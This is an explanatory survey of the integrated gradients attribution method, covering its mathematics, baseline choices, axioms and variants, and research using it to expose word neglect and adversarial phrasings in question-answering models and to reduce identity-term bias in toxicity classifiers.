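# Uses of integrated gradients since 2017 and what they revealed about models

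## What does integrated gradients compute, and what must the user choose?

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining individual predictions of neural networks. For a single input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a patient's record, it assigns each part a number for how much that part raised or lowered the trained network's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried it on two image models, two text models and a model of molecules. Researchers in medicine, biology, chemistry and the physical sciences have since used it to find out what their own models rely on. IG is appealing partly because it requires no change to the network and no retraining, only repeated gradient computations, which every deep-learning library supports.

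The attribution scores depend on the user's choices, above all which output to explain and which reference input to compare against.

### From a slope to a score

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one or more numbers. The features of a photograph are the brightness values of its pixels, and a network that classifies photographs returns one score per class. Integrated gradients (IG) explains one output at a time, usually the highest class score. We write F(x) for that output at the input x, and x₁, x₂ and so on for the features of x.

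The gradient of F contains one slope per feature, which measures how fast the output would change if that feature alone increased slightly. An attribution also contains one number per feature, but that number measures how much the feature contributed to the actual output. In a linear model, multiplying a feature's slope by its value gives exactly what the feature adds to the output. For example, if F = 2x₁ + 5x₂, the slopes are 2 and 5, and the features add 2x₁ and 5x₂.

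Multiplying slope by value can fail badly for nonlinear models. ReLU, a common network component, returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), an example from the 2017 paper, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so slope times value gives x no credit, even though x is the only feature and changing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This flattening is called saturation, and it also occurs in large networks. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gradually faded in photographs and recorded the output of Inception V4, an image classifier. The score of the correct class rose early in the fade and barely changed afterwards.

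IG avoids the problem by collecting slopes along the way from a reference input, the baseline x′, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travelled. In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and x receives an attribution of 1. (The features need not be inputs: researchers have applied the same calculation to neurons and connections inside a network.)

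A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

With m = 10 the points in the example are 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2. Four of them lie below 1 and have slope 1. The point x = 1 sits on the kink, where the slope has no single value and the software has to assign one; suppose it assigns 0. The sum is then 2 × 4/10 = 0.8. With m = 100, 49 points lie below the kink and the sum is 0.98. (Had the software assigned a slope of 1 at the kink, both sums would equal exactly 1.)

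A user who does not know the true value can still detect the shortfall, because the attributions of all features should sum to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. Here the difference is 1, so the sum misses it by 20% with ten steps and by 2% with a hundred. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5%, and they advise developers to check it each time and raise m if the gap is larger. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, whose output is highly nonlinear along the line. The check covers only the arithmetic, so the total can be right even when the division among the features is misleading.

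### The baseline

The baseline represents missing information. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by arguing that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black image as the baseline for image models and word embeddings set to zero for text models.

The choice of baseline can change the attributions, even for a simple function of two features. Consider F = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 3), where the output is 3. With the baseline (0, 0), the slope for x₁ along the line equals the current value of x₂, which averages 1.5, and x₁ changes by 1, so its attribution is 1.5. The slope for x₂ equals the current value of x₁, which averages 0.5, and x₂ changes by 3, so its attribution is also 1.5. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ does not change, so its attribution is 0 and x₂ receives all 3. Both results satisfy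 completeness. Both baselines also have an output of 0, so the paper's advice to pick a baseline with a near-zero score gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Both answers are valid because they compare the same output with different starting points. In one, both features are absent, and in the other, x₁ already has its value. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts this as a possible advantage of the method, since an explicit baseline makes the comparison explicit. It also warns that the average state of the system, a common baseline in that field, may never occur in nature.

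Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), any feature whose value equals its baseline value scores exactly zero, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero, and Sturmfels and colleagues show a correctly classified killer whale whose black body is missing from the attribution map. In their more worrying medical example, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's record shows a blood sugar of 0. With a baseline of zeros, the attribution for blood sugar is 0, although such a value would be fatal.

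Other single baselines also have problems. The image that differs most from the input avoids the blind spot for black, but it contains so much information about the input that it poorly represents absence. A blurred copy of the input favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise matches some pixels by chance and hides them. Users still need to consider the baseline when software provides a default. PyHealth, a library for medical prediction models, uses a baseline close to zero for continuous measurements unless the user supplies another. This is sensible if the measurements have been rescaled so that zero means average, but much less sensible for blood sugar in its raw units. In April 2026, *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) still listed dependence on the baseline as the most notable practical limitation of IG.

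### Averaging over many baselines

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed to replace the single baseline with the data itself. Their variant, expected gradients, is the average of the IG attributions over baselines drawn from a set of examples D, usually the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ from D and α between 0 and 1 of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

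If D contained only the two baselines of the product example, (0, 0) and (1, 0), expected gradients would give 0.75 to x₁ and 2.25 to x₂. Completeness holds in a modified form, with the attributions adding up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. A score therefore measures how the input differs from typical inputs, and a black pixel can receive attribution because most other photographs are not black at that spot.

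In practice the software draws one baseline and one value of α at random for each term and averages over k draws. Erion and colleagues designed expected gradients partly to penalise undesirable attributions during training, where one draw per example was enough. One draw is far too few to explain a trained model. Sturmfels and colleagues observed that expected gradients needs more samples than IG for its total to converge, because it averages over baselines as well as over the path. In Erion and colleagues' benchmarks on synthetic data, expected gradients did better than plain IG on 17 of 18 scores, mostly by a few per cent. The user must still choose the set of examples that baselines are drawn from, since a different set gives different attributions.

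### Words, diagnosis codes and other discrete inputs

A straight-line path requires inputs that can change smoothly, but software stores each word or medical code as an index in a table. In an example from the PyHealth documentation, a four-step path from 0, the index for an empty slot, to 245, an index for type 2 diabetes, passes through 61.25, 122.5 and 183.75. The table has no entry 61.25, so the program stops with an error. Rounding would not help, because entry 122 is an unrelated diagnosis.

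The remedy is to interpolate between embeddings. A language model first looks up an embedding for each word, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers that represents the word inside the model. IG can run from a baseline embedding to the actual one, and the user then adds up the scores across the vector to get one score per word. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of zeros. No word has this embedding, but they treat it as the extreme case of an unimportant word because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors.

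In a language model, the points on the straight line between the baseline and a word's embedding generally don't correspond to words, so the gradients there describe the model on inputs it never receives in use. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the line with a chain of points chosen to lie close to the embeddings of real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) keeps evenly spaced points on the line and looks for the vocabulary words nearest to each one.

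### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues did not rest their case for IG on measured performance. When an attribution looks odd, the fault may lie with the model, with the attribution method, or with the artificial inputs used to test it, and they could think of no experiment that would tell these apart. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any good method should have:

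- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. A feature on which the function does not depend at all gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however different their internal wiring.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
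- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Several other attribution methods fail at least one of these requirements. Raw gradients fail sensitivity, as the ReLU example shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer, fail implementation invariance.

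The paper then argues that IG is special among path methods, which add up slopes along some route from baseline to input, straight or not. It uses a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to support the claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the half of sensitivity that concerns irrelevant features. It then uses symmetry to select the straight line, which is IG's route. For the function x₁ · x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), a route that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives them scores of 0 and 1, although the two features play identical parts. The straight line gives each feature a score of one half.

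Later mathematicians found gaps in this reasoning. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom et al., 2022) points out that completeness implies sensitivity for IG and for paths on which no feature reverses direction, but not for attribution methods in general, contrary to the original claim. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds the condition that no feature may score below zero when the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. Even with this condition, the axioms that come before symmetry lead to averages over many paths, with a single path as a special case.

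The 2017 paper concedes that another method, Shapley–Shubik, also passes all of its tests. Shapley–Shubik switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages the credit each feature gets over all possible orders. The two methods can give different answers. For the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik gives half to each. The paper calls a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

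The axioms rule out certain defects, but none of them determines which baseline to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, notes that each proof of uniqueness assumes a particular class of methods and a particular path. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) regard the axioms as necessary and desirable but perhaps not sufficient for a meaningful explanation.

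### Paths other than the straight line

Newer variants mostly try to remove speckle, the scattered scores that IG places on pixels unrelated to the class. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) traced part of it to the straight-line path, which brightens all pixels together and can cross regions where the output has steep slopes in directions that the path does not follow. These slopes add almost nothing to the total, but they leave non-zero scores on individual pixels, which do not cancel because the slopes are similar from step to step. Guided IG therefore chooses its path as it goes, at each step moving only the tenth of the unfinished pixels with the smallest slopes towards their final values. Completeness still holds. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) fix the order beforehand.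 They use singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into components, then introduce the large components, which carry the broad shapes, before the small ones, which carry texture and noise.

Both teams report gains on images. For an Inception v2 classifier, Guided IG raised agreement with human outlines of the object from 0.655 to 0.712, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On retina photographs, it lowered agreement from 0.833 to 0.619. Agreement recovered to 0.863 only when Kapishnikov and colleagues forced the path back to the straight line at 20 points. For a ResNet18 classifier, Spectral IG roughly doubled a score based on adding and deleting the marked pixels, from 0.159 to 0.342, and took about 16% more computing time. In a pilot on text, Spectral IG came close to plain IG only with a setting that makes the path nearly straight again.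 Kim and colleagues add that a path that is optimal in their sense does not guarantee that the scores match what the network uses.

These results are evidence against a 2017 claim that the axioms rule out artefacts of the method itself. IG satisfies all the axioms, yet changing only the path removes some of the speckle.

### A typical result, and how to read it

The best-known demonstration in the 2017 paper uses GoogleNet, a 2014 image classifier, on photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Sundararajan and colleagues attributed the score of the top class to the pixels, using a black image as the baseline. They added up the attributions of each pixel's three colour values and scaled that pixel's brightness by the total. The result is a heatmap, a picture of the attributions laid over the input. Beside each heatmap they printed one made by multiplying the gradient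 at the photograph itself by the pixel values. The IG heatmaps trace the distinctive parts of the objects more clearly, and in the photograph of a fireboat the simple gradients highlight irrelevant regions.

That comparison relies on readers judging a small set of photographs by eye. One shows a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, and the heatmap marks both the insect and the leaf. The network may have learned to associate leaves with butterflies, or the method may have put credit in the wrong place, and we can't tell which from the picture alone. Display choices add to the uncertainty. For instance, Sturmfels and colleagues plot absolute values, so pixels that lowered the score look as bright as pixels that raised it by the same amount. They also cap the top 1% of values so that a few extreme pixels don't make the rest look dark.

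Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They warn against confusing the two, because an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Agreement with human outlines, the measure on which Guided IG improved, tests plausibility. On that test, an edge detector, which does not use the network, scored 0.610, compared with 0.655 for IG.

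Sturmfels and colleagues changed the brightness of the top left corner in images of handwritten digits so that it encoded the correct answer. A network trained on these images reached over 99% accuracy. The corner is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data without being a sound reason for it. An edge detector outlined the digit, which looks like a good explanation, while expected gradients marked the corner. When the researchers deleted the corner from the test images, they found that the predictions depended heavily on it, so the expected gradients map was the faithful one even though it looked odd.

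Their experiment combines two common kinds of test for attributions. A known-answer test uses data or models built so that the experimenter knows beforehand which features should matter. A perturbation test changes the features that an attribution marks as important, or as unimportant, and measures how the output changes. For natural data, nobody knows the right answer, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem because different indirect tests can give different results.

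Even a perfectly faithful attribution leaves out how features interact and what logic the network uses, and Sundararajan and colleagues say at the end of their paper that they have addressed neither. For example, with baseline (0, 0), the product x₁ · x₂ and the sum 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ have the same output at (1, 3), and both give each feature an attribution of 1.5. Yet setting x₁ to 0 reduces the product to 0 and only halves the sum. Integrated Hessians, an extension that Wang and colleagues describe, applies IG to the IG scores to get a score for each pair of features, which is 0.75 for the product and 0 for the sum. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 50 million such pairs, and a full list of their scores would still not show the steps the network took to compute its output.

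## Do question-answering models read the whole question?

Question-answering models are convenient for testing attributions because most people know which words in a question matter and how changing them should affect the answer. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, applied IG to three models, which answered questions about photographs, tables and passages of text. They looked for scores that seemed wrong, such as a near-zero score for a noun or a high score for "how", then rewrote the questions to see whether the answers changed as expected from the scores. All three models neglected important words. Researchers later applied the same procedure to models of molecules.

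The baseline kept the original photograph, table or passage but replaced the question with padding symbols, which fill unused positions in the input. Because the photograph stays the same, all of the attribution goes to the words, and the scores measure how the full question changes the model's output from what it gives for the photograph alone.

For some photographs, the image model gave the same top answer with and without the question. Mudrakarta and colleagues left these cases out of the word scores, which reveal little when the question does not change the answer. The scores therefore cover only questions that changed the model's answer, and the cases in which it needed the question least appear only in the accuracy tests.

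### Photographs

The image model, which Kazemi and Elqursh published in 2017, answers questions by classification, choosing from the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data. It correctly answered 61.1% of the validation questions in VQA 1.0, a collection of crowdsourced questions about everyday photographs. The best model at the time reached 66.7%.

One question about a photograph of a building was "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and the model correctly answered "very". Only a few words had high attribution scores, among them "how" and "bricks". Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced some of the low-scoring words to ask how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking, and the model still answered "very". They use the term overstability for cases where the question's meaning changes but the model's answer doesn't.

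To measure overstability across the whole validation set, Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked words by how often each was among the top-scoring words of a question. They then deleted all but the top-ranked words from every question. With only the word "color" left, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy, but it kept 44.3% with no words at all, or about 27 correct answers in 100. The next words in the ranking were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The researchers suspect that the model uses such words to determine the type of answer, such as a colour or a number, and then chooses among the few answers of that type that suit the photograph. They conclude that it relies largely on the image. However, their test never removed the image, so some of the 44.3% could come from answers that are common in the data.

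In a second test, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". Averaged over ten such nouns, the model kept the same answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Some of these answers may have stayed the same by coincidence, since a yes/no question has only two likely answers. The researchers did not repeat the swap with high-scoring nouns, which would have shown how much the choice of noun matters.

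The third test did include a comparison. It used three prefixes that add nothing to a question's meaning but contain words with high scores, and three control prefixes made of words with low scores.

| Prefix | Number of words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 6 | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | 4 | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | 5 | 31.7% |
| All three high-scoring prefixes combined | | 19% |
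| "tell me" | 2 | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 2 | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | 4 | 49.8% |
| All three control prefixes combined | | 46.9% |

In the combined rows, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly with each of the three prefixes.

Any prefix makes a question longer and less like the training data, so a drop in accuracy alone would not show that the attributions had found the right words. The control prefixes lowered accuracy by 14 points, which is roughly the effect of adding any phrase. The high-scoring prefixes lowered it by 42 points, and the extra 28 points are the evidence that the attributions identified words with unusual influence on this model.

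The control phrases are shorter on average, which could account for part of the gap. But accuracy was 17 points lower with "in not many words" than with "answer this for me", and both have four words. Three handwritten phrases in each group is still a small sample. Mudrakarta and colleagues also did not compare IG with other methods. A simpler method, such as plain gradients, might have found equally damaging words.

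### Tables

The second model, Neural Programmer, answers questions about Wikipedia tables by building a four-step program. At each step, it selects an operation and a column of the table. For example, it can find the person with the lowest score by selecting "reset" twice, then "min" on the score column and "print" on the name column. It correctly answered 33.5% of the validation questions in the WikiTableQuestions dataset. Mudrakarta and colleagues used IG to explain each selection separately, so every word received a score for each step.

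Neural Programmer answered the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?" by selecting "prev", which here excludes the last row, and then "first", which takes the top row. The answer was right only because the table listed the nations in order of rank. A sound program would look for the largest number in the gold column.

For the mistaken choice of "first", the word "gold" scored 0.98 and triggered the operation, while "most", which indicates a maximum, scored −0.62. An additional input that records matches between the question and the column names scored 1.96, more than any word. All the scores for this choice add up to 0.99, as completeness would require if the probability of "first" rose from about 0 to about 1. With the empty question, the model would have selected "max" at this step, so the full question moved it away from the appropriate operation.

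Mudrakarta and colleagues then measured how far the model depended on row order by running it on a perturbed version of the validation tables, which other researchers had prepared. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. They suggest training on perturbed tables as a remedy, and note that this had raised another model's accuracy on the same dataset by 7%.

The table alone also shaped many programs. On average, 36.9% of the operations the model selected were the same as those it selected for an empty question. For tables of Olympic medals, the program for the empty question often included "prev". Mudrakarta and colleagues traced this to column names such as "rank", "gold" and "bronze", and suggested that the model had learned to skip a final row of totals. But some medal tables have no such row, and the column names don't show whether there is one, so the model may drop a real country.

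To attack the model through the question, they again wrote phrases from high-scoring words. The word "not", for example, pushed the model towards "next", "last" and "min", none of which it should trigger. Combined, four such phrases added before or after the questions reduced accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Two control phrases, "please answer" and "do you know", reduced it to 27.1%. Four phrases have more chances to break a question than two, but even the first two attack phrases alone, "in not a lot of words" and "if its all the same", reduced accuracy to 5.6%.

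Deleting words also caused errors. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and removing it made the answer wrong. Mudrakarta and colleagues removed a handpicked list of such stop words from the questions the model had answered correctly, and overall accuracy fell to 28.5%. About one correct answer in seven therefore depended on words that people often leave out when typing a search.

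### Passages of text

The third model finds the answer to a question within a paragraph. Jia and Liang had shown in 2017 that such models are easy to mislead by adding to the paragraph a sentence that resembles an answer but does not change the correct one. Mudrakarta and colleagues asked whether attributions could predict which added sentences would mislead the model.

In one example, the question was where Victoria ranks in Australia according to gross state product, and "Australia" had a high score. A sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not mislead the model, but a version that kept the word "Australia" did. In another question, "Super" in "Super Bowl XXIV" had a low score, and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the model's answer.

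Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 attacks on questions that the model had originally answered correctly. When the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest. This supports the scores, but less directly than the prefix test, because the researchers didn't vary the words while holding everything else fixed. A sentence that keeps the important words may also resemble the question more closely in other ways. They also restored high-scoring words in five failed attacks, and all five then succeeded. In three of the five, however, they also moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph, which may have contributed to the success.

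### Questions asked by blind people

Mudrakarta and colleagues concede that their added phrases may seem unrealistic. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, tried similar phrases on VizWiz, where they would be more natural. VizWiz is a dataset of photographs that blind people took and the often conversational questions they asked about them. Many of the photographs are unsuitable or don't match the question, so "unanswerable" is often the correct response.

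VizWiz was too small to give reliable scores for common words, so Halbe computed IG on a model for VQA v2, a larger dataset of questions about everyday photographs. He used the empty question as the baseline. The words "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how" consistently scored high. He built phrases from these and other generic words and added them to the VizWiz questions for two models, including Pythia, which had won the VizWiz challenge in 2018.

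Without added phrases, Pythia was correct on 53% of the questions and responded "unanswerable" to 58%. When Halbe put "in not many words" and "what is the answer to" in front of every question, accuracy fell to 38.16% and the share of "unanswerable" responses rose to 97%. Accuracy with an empty question was 35.43%, so the prefix removed more than four-fifths of the accuracy that the questions had added. A blind user who began requests with a polite preamble like this would be told that almost all of them were unanswerable.

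Halbe's evidence about the attributions themselves is weaker, because he tested no neutral phrases. The phrase "answer this for me", a control in the 2018 study, reduced Pythia's accuracy to 46.27%, compared with 42.29% for "in not many words". This 4-point gap is much smaller than the 17-point gap between the same phrases in 2018. The comparison is imperfect because "this" was one of Halbe's high-scoring words, but much of the drop in accuracy may have come from adding any phrase at all.

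Halbe also swapped words to change the meaning of questions, and Pythia mostly responded "unanswerable". He takes this as a sign of robustness, and it is the opposite of the 2018 result, in which three-quarters of the answers stayed the same when the question's subject was changed. But Pythia also gave this response to 91% of questions that began with the harmless phrase "in not many words", so the response doesn't show that the model noticed the change in meaning.

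### Do current models still ignore words?

The models of 2018 and 2020 are obsolete. Current vision-language models combine a large language model with an image encoder and can write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list. Researchers have mostly studied how these models use questions by removing or rewording text and checking whether the answers change, without using IG.

The closest repeat of the empty-question test is *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026). Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues wrote 2,366 questions about images connected with Polish culture and language, then tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B with the questions removed. Accuracy fell to 0% on questions that require a written answer and to between 45% and 53% on yes/no questions, which is about chance. On multiple-choice questions, where the models still saw the answer options, accuracy was between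 39.5% and 56%, only 5 to 17 points lower than with the question. Guessing can't explain these multiple-choice scores. A random guesser would get 0.38% of items right, because an item counted as correct only if the model chose the right option in every rotation of the list.

Averaged over the three formats, GPT-5.4 kept half of its accuracy without the question, slightly more than the 44.3% of the 2018 model. The figures are similar for different reasons. The older model always chose from a list of 3,000 likely answers, while GPT-5.4 kept its accuracy only in formats that supplied the possible answers. A model that succeeds without the question may still use it when it is present. Kołos and colleagues suggest that the image may fit the correct option best, or that some wrong options are implausible. Either would be a flaw in the test items. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang,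 Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such items. It withholds the text or the image from a range of models and combines the results with an estimate of how much information each input carries about the answer.

Questions with false premises, such as "How spherical are the bricks?", are a modern counterpart to the swapped-subject test. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of such questions, covering thirteen kinds of premise, and found that multimodal models still struggled to recognise them. This is the clearest recent sign that models ignore words in the question, although it comes from the models' responses and not from attributions. A model may also process the false word and answer anyway, which would be a different fault.

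Oliveira Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, tested navigation models, which steer an agent through a building according to written instructions. They deleted groups of one, three or five words from the instructions. The deletions left the planned path unchanged in only 3% of samples for a model called NaVILA, but in 48% for another, AwareVLN. Oliveira Makowski and colleagues think that AwareVLN infers the missing words from the rest of the instruction. If so, an unchanged path shows that the model can do without the deleted words, but not that it ignores them when they are present.

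Other researchers found models that react too strongly to wording. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, added harmless details, such as an object's colour or position, to 1,000 questions and used crowdworkers to check that people still gave equivalent answers. The accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Claude-3.5-Sonnet on yes/no and numerical questions fell in almost every comparison, by up to 13%. A larger follow-up, *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026), added the open model LLaVA-7B and found that the effect on a model could depend heavily on which other model had rewritten the questions.

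*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from models that also explain their answers. Asked why a skier was "wearing" goggles, a model answered that they protected her eyes. When "wearing" was changed to "using", it answered that she was taking a photograph. The study found synonyms with a tool called BERT-Attack, not with IG. Its models were based on DistilGPT2, a small language model, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

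Some models now have the opposite problem to the one from 2018, relying on the question and making little use of the image. In *SurgCheck* (2026), a model fine-tuned to answer questions about surgery was 79.4% accurate at identifying the action with the image and 72.6% accurate without it. The wording revealed much of the answer, and accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the names of instruments with "tool". Other tests are much harder without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that 46% of questions were answered correctly without the image, but that counts any question that at least one of five models got right.

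Researchers still apply IG to vision-language models, but for other purposes. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attributions to choose which tokens (words or pieces of an image) to act on when steering a model's behaviour, and found IG more reliable than the other gradient methods it compared. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses a baseline that replaces the user's text with padding and the image with a black one, so the attributions are split between the words and the image instead of covering only the words. It calculated them with 8 steps, fewer than the inventors of IG recommend.

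Scores for words and images are also hard to compare. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports that common attribution methods underestimate visual evidence, so text such as the answer options often scores higher than the parts of the image that matter for the question. A low image score may therefore reflect the method rather than the model. The empty-question baseline of 2018 avoided this problem by comparing words only with other words.

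Current models may not share the neglect of nouns either. *From Vision to Language* (2026) blocked the flow of information from the image to individual words in the answer options, and nouns were consistently among the words most affected. But this method tracks where a model combines words in the answer options with the image, so the result can't be compared directly with the low IG scores from 2018 for nouns in the questions.

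## Which words drive text classifiers and translators, and can the finding be used to correct them?

In question answering, attributions helped researchers find words that made a model fail. Researchers have also used attributions to correct text classifiers, by penalising a model during training when it relies on the wrong words. The penalty can make a classifier treat different groups of people more alike, but a low attribution score for a word such as "gay" or "Muslim" does not prove that it has done so.

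### Trigger words and word alignment

The 2017 paper that introduced IG included two demonstrations on text. In the first, Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to sort questions about Wikipedia tables by the kind of answer they seek, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Programmers often write rules for this task by hand, such as one that classifies questions starting with "when" as seeking a date. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had found rules that people had missed.

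Most of the high-scoring phrases matched familiar rules, such as "how many" for numbers. The phrase "total number" was new, and a programmer could add it to a hand-written system. The scores also showed that the network wrongly treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", a link that only an accident of the training data could explain.

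Sundararajan and colleagues did not report how often the new rule holds, and it has exceptions. For example, the answer to "which team scored the highest total number of points?" is a name. They also did not test whether replacing "charles" with another name changed the prediction. Both hypotheses drawn from the attributions were good and would have been easy to test.

The second demonstration used a translation system built from LSTMs, networks that read a sentence in order and carry a memory from word to word. Sundararajan and colleagues computed a separate set of scores for each piece of the output, using a baseline that set every input embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. When the system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" as "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren", most of the score for "und" went to "and", and most of the score for "Morgen" went to "morning".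 The scores aligned the two sentences word by word, but computing them took the 100 to 1,000 steps mentioned earlier.

Translation systems of that period already contained attention weights, which control how much each input word feeds into each output word and can also serve as an alignment. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attention misses some of an input word's influence because the word can also affect the output through the network's memory, whereas IG covers every route. *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (2019) applied IG to the Transformer, the design that replaced LSTMs in translation. It combined the scores across the output words to estimate each input word's importance to the whole translation, and some input words had negative scores.

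Anyone who reads both languages can check whether such an alignment matches a dictionary, but a match only makes the alignment plausible. The 2017 paper did not test whether deleting "and" made "und" disappear.

### Putting attributions into the training objective

A developer who finds a trigger like "charles" can collect more varied data or delete the word. A more direct remedy is to add the attributions to the quantity that training minimises, known as the loss. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used this loss:

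loss = task loss + λ × Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the IG score of word i, tᵢ is the score that the developer wants it to have, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers only words on a list that the developer supplies, so all other words are free to take any score. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model classifies a batch of texts, and the software computes the task loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability.
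2. The software computes IG for the listed words in those texts.
3. It squares the gap between each score and its target, adds up the squares and multiplies the sum by λ.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

When the target is 0, the model can lower the penalty only by making the listed words contribute less to its output. Liu and Avci set λ to 1,000,000, so a single listed word with a score of 0.001 adds 1 to the loss. The task loss is only about 0.7 when the model is undecided between two labels, so this setting nearly bans the model from using the listed words.

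The penalty slows training because, at every step, the software must compute a whole path of gradients and then work out how the resulting scores would change with the model's parameters. Training took Liu and Avci 30 minutes with 50 points on the path and six minutes with 10, compared with one minute without the penalty.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, found a way to avoid the path for some networks. Each layer of a network usually multiplies its inputs by weights and then adds a constant, called a bias. If a network has no biases and uses components such as ReLU, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The slopes are then equal everywhere on the line from a baseline of zeros to the input, so their average is the slope at the input, and one gradient computation gives the exact IG scores.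 Hesse and colleagues report that removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little in two applications. They also found that the less compute-intensive alternative from Erion and colleagues, expected gradients with a single draw, made the penalty less effective.

### Toxicity classifiers and identity terms

Liu and Avci developed their penalty for classifiers that flag toxic comments. They trained a small convolutional network, which detects short runs of words, on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Human raters had marked 9.7% of the comments as toxic. The network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085. IG assigned most of the first score to the word "gay". A classifier can learn to treat such a word as a sign of toxicity when it appears disproportionately often in insults in the training data.

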